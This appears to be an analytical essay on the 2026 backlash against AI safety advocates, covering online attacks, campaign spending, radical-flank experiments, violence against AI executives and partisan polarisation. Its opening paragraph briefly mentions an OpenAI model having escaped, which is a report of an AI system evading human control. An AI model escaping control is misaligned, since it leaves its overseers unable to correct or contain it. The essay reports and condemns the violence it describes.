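The message received 173 million views in less than three weeks. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and attracted far less attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing. By September, OpenAI's escaped model and its mathematical breakthroughs had already made people outside the industry wonder whether they should pay attention.

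Attacks on safety advocates followed almost at once. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, describes posts that called the advocates "doomers", linked them to effective altruism and the "woke left", or accused them of running a paid influence campaign. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

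To find out who was spreading these attacks, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts. Johnston identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. Each argument had existed before but became much more common just after the resignation and an essay by Amodei calling for "pacing" the development of AI. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry, its political groups or the White House. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast.

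Johnston has a stake in this conclusion because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies on their safety promises. Johnston searched for accounts making these attacks, so the results can show which were most vocal but not how common such opinions were among Twitter users. If many people simply reacted to the same news, one would also expect a sudden increase after a famous resignation. Shared funding and overlapping membership are better evidence of coordination than timing. Johnston concedes that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism.

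Some of the critics had no known ties to the industry. Johnston names the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and Jim Stewartson on the left, who dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Duncan, a software engineer, wrote a long history of the community that produced many of the warnings. Duncan covers abusive behaviour, race science and sympathy for autocracy, and asks why the public should trust people from that community now. Such questions are fair for anyone who seeks influence over policy, but answering them doesn't help determine whether a powerful AI system could escape human control.

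Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputes news reports that presented Coxon as a programmer who looked at the work one day and became alarmed. Goertzel, who has long worked on building human-level AI, says Coxon already held these fears before joining either company, and that a network of allies helped publicise the resignation. Goertzel accepts that the fears seem sincere. A campaign that leaves out this kind of history gives its critics something to expose, even if the history is harmless.

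### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

Critics have argued that companies promote fear of AI for profit, whether to advertise how powerful their products are, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander calls all of these theories clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

Alexander's first argument is that experts outside the large companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Several people also gave up a lot of money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

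Alexander then shows that some company leaders had these fears before their companies existed. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded. Alexander also argues that such plots would be extremely foolish. This seems right for at least one version of the theory, since a company that only wanted to look powerful could boast about curing diseases without giving legislators a reason to restrict it.

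The evidence about independent experts is the strongest part of the reply, but it doesn't show that disaster is close. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both reports can be accurate, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of disaster without expecting it soon.

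Alexander's history of Amodei is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but sincere people can still benefit from the rules they propose. Amodei could fear superintelligence and also prefer the version of a law that costs Anthropic least. Goertzel and Alexander draw opposite conclusions from similar facts. Goertzel thinks Coxon's long-held fears suggest an organised campaign, while Alexander thinks Amodei's suggest that there is no plot. Long-held fears are compatible with either conclusion, so critics and defenders would do better to argue about what a particular bill would do.

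### Did the attacks reduce public support?

No published data show that the September attacks made the public less supportive of safeguards. Johnston writes that the effort is "in many ways" working, but the examples concern politicians and the White House. The one relevant poll Johnston cites, by Blue Rose Research, suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than it had in the previous year. But an issue can become more important to people who oppose regulation as well as to those who want it.

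The November elections give no sign of a collapse in support either, though many issues besides AI affected the results. The AI Policy Institute could produce better evidence by repeating its June survey. If support for safety standards had fallen mainly among people who had seen the attacks, that would suggest the attacks were working.

A backlash among officials can do damage without changing public opinion. For example, a president who calls the danger a hoax can refuse to sign a popular bill.

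### Campaign money on both sides

The industry and its critics both spent heavily on the midterms. AI interest groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the campaign by the end of September (Terpstra, 2026, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Leading the Future and Public First, the pro-safeguards network that Anthropic helped to fund, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures The Intercept took from federal election records (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

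The two networks spent about 42% of that money, $21.3 million, supporting or opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The defeat may discourage other legislators from writing such bills, but one primary is poor evidence about what voters think of AI rules. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

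The industry spent more cautiously after that. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it reported holding $34 million in cash. Across all the AI super PACs, 5% of direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. The bipartisan backlash that Sledge described suggests that the industry's attempt to stop regulation also provoked opposition.

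Each side's funding makes the other's accusations more believable. Leading the Future can point to Anthropic's $40 million when it says that fear of AI is a corporate scheme, and Public First can point to investors in OpenAI. A teachers' union that joins either side may have to defend a donor it did not choose.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

Campaigners worry that extreme allies will discredit them, or hope that those allies will make them look reasonable. Sociologists call these allies a "radical flank". Their effects are usually hard to study because groups with more radical aims also tend to use more radical tactics.

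Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of radical demands and radical tactics separately in online experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate experiment, everyone read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The activists in the description either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

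| Aim of the first group | Support for the moderate group if the first group was peaceful | Support for the moderate group if the first group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| End fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all fossil fuels within one year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

The moderate group was a little more popular when the other group threw stones. People were also more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions, with an average score of 53.1 compared with 48.9. The moderates looked less extreme next to the stone-throwers, and participants identified with them more. The other group's aims had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. An earlier experiment on animal rights had similar results, and radical tactics did not reduce support for the movement's wider goals in either experiment.

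Radical groups themselves paid a price. Both radical aims and radical tactics sharply reduced support for the group that adopted them.

In these experiments, a group with radical aims had no detectable effect, good or bad, on the moderate group beside it, so there is little support for some campaigners' hope that demanding a pause will make mandatory testing look moderate. The result also means that organisations that want testing probably have less to fear from PauseAI's demands than they might suppose.

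The results do not justify violence, even as a tactic. Participants read about two clearly separate groups, one straight after the other, which Simpson and colleagues say may have helped produce the contrast they found. In real life, opponents work hard to blur that distinction. The experiment also described stones hitting cars, not homes where children might be sleeping.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radical groups can help by drawing attention to an issue, but that violence can bring a whole movement down. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose protests were disruptive but nonviolent and blocked major roads. The public disliked these tactics, but the Lab credits the group with raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress.

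### Violence against AI companies

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat an activist had allegedly made. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI also forbids its members to do anything illegal.

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, then released them pending further investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

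The man accused of the firebombing had written online about extinction risk and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, while many Reddit and Instagram users joked about it or praised it. Those comments can't show how many people approved, because people who were horrified had less reason to post.

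The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed "doomers" and their incendiary language for the attack. It would be hard to show that warnings of extinction caused one man's alleged crime, because millions of people have heard them and stayed peaceful. Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings have led to less violence against oil executives than one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

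Still, the content of a message could influence the few people already inclined to violence. Someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone, and that no lawful method can stop them, may conclude that attacking them is justified. Campaigners can be open about their fears and still challenge the belief that lawful methods are useless, by giving people a vote to influence or a meeting to attend. Transformer suggests that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, though nobody has tested this with AI campaigns.

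Campaigners can also be careful about their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after he started, over old podcast remarks. Sherman had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the technology down. Separating from him quickly made it harder for opponents to treat the remark as the Center's view.

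No published survey compares support for safeguards just before and just after the attack on Altman's home. The AI Policy Institute found large majorities for safety standards two months later, so support didn't vanish. But without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, nobody can tell whether it had fallen by a few points.

### Do partisan champions drive away the other side?

Before the September attacks, Republicans and Democrats had similar views on AI. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails.

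Many campaigners fear losing this agreement. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI safety must "at all costs" avoid becoming partisan the way climate change has in the United States. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the money going to rival camps has already polarised the field. Hickok says policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against, which distracts them from AI's effects on civil rights.

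The journalist Garrison Lovely, who posts on LessWrong as garrison, thinks these fears are exaggerated. He argues that when an issue is popular, a politician who adopts it gains support and the issue loses nothing. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal occupation of Minneapolis because the policies were unpopular and intense criticism from Democrats hurt him. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users shared his post and said he was right for once. Lovely also expects Trump to remain the key decision-maker for two more years. Changing his mind will take a lot of public pressure, and many of the commentators with the largest audiences are partisan.

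These examples show that partisan criticism can influence a president, but not how it affects the opinions of the president's own voters. Those voters may turn against a proposal because of who backs it. The Green New Deal lost much of its Republican support once voters learned who was behind it.

Both arguments can be right, but about different issues. People can judge tariffs by the price of groceries, whatever their party's leaders tell them. The Green New Deal was new to most voters, so Republicans had little to judge it by besides its sponsors' names and hostile coverage. Data centres are more like tariffs, because residents can see the building and read the electricity bill. Off switches and safety tests are more like the Green New Deal, because few people have experience of them. Support for them is therefore probably more vulnerable if party leaders take opposite sides.

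Trump's "HOAX" post is a natural test of Lovely's claim. If the claim is right, Republican support for safety standards should have stayed near its June level, at least among those who care about the issue. Better wording alone is unlikely to prevent a partisan split. In the climate megastudy, messages had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats, even though the parties were already far apart.

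Campaigners can try to reach both parties through champions in each. Humans First recruited Amy Kremer, a conservative organiser, and made her its chair in April 2026. The Dossier treated such recruitment as part of the deception it alleged. That accusation would have been harder to make against an organisation that conservatives had founded and funded.

### Backlash and ordinary opposition

Suppose a state is about to pass a bill requiring independent tests that will delay each new model by four months. A company that expects to lose sales will oppose it whether the bill's supporters talk about extinction, suicidal teenagers or hospital tools that families can trust. The company will fight hardest when the bill is close to passing and the company has allies in government. Campaigners can't prevent this opposition by changing their message, and a campaign that never meets it may be asking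 for too little.

A backlash against the message itself is more likely when the audience hears about only one remedy and their party has opposed it for years. It is also more likely when the speaker profits from the technology or names a date for the disaster, or when the public can't distinguish peaceful organisations from people who threaten violence. The risk grows when leaders of only one party take up the cause before most voters have formed a view. The evidence is strongest for disliked remedies, which researchers have tested in experiments, and weakest for violence over AI, where there are only a few incidents.

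In practice the two kinds of hostility are hard to separate, because companies and their allies look for weaknesses in a campaign they would have opposed anyway. Among the lines of attack Johnston identified, calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" targets the messengers, and linking AI safety to the "woke left" appeals to conservatives' party loyalty. Both attacks would be less convincing against a campaign with messengers from both parties and open finances. But another line of attack, that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary, is about the remedy. Even a campaign with faultless messengers would have to explain why paying damages after a catastrophe is not enough.
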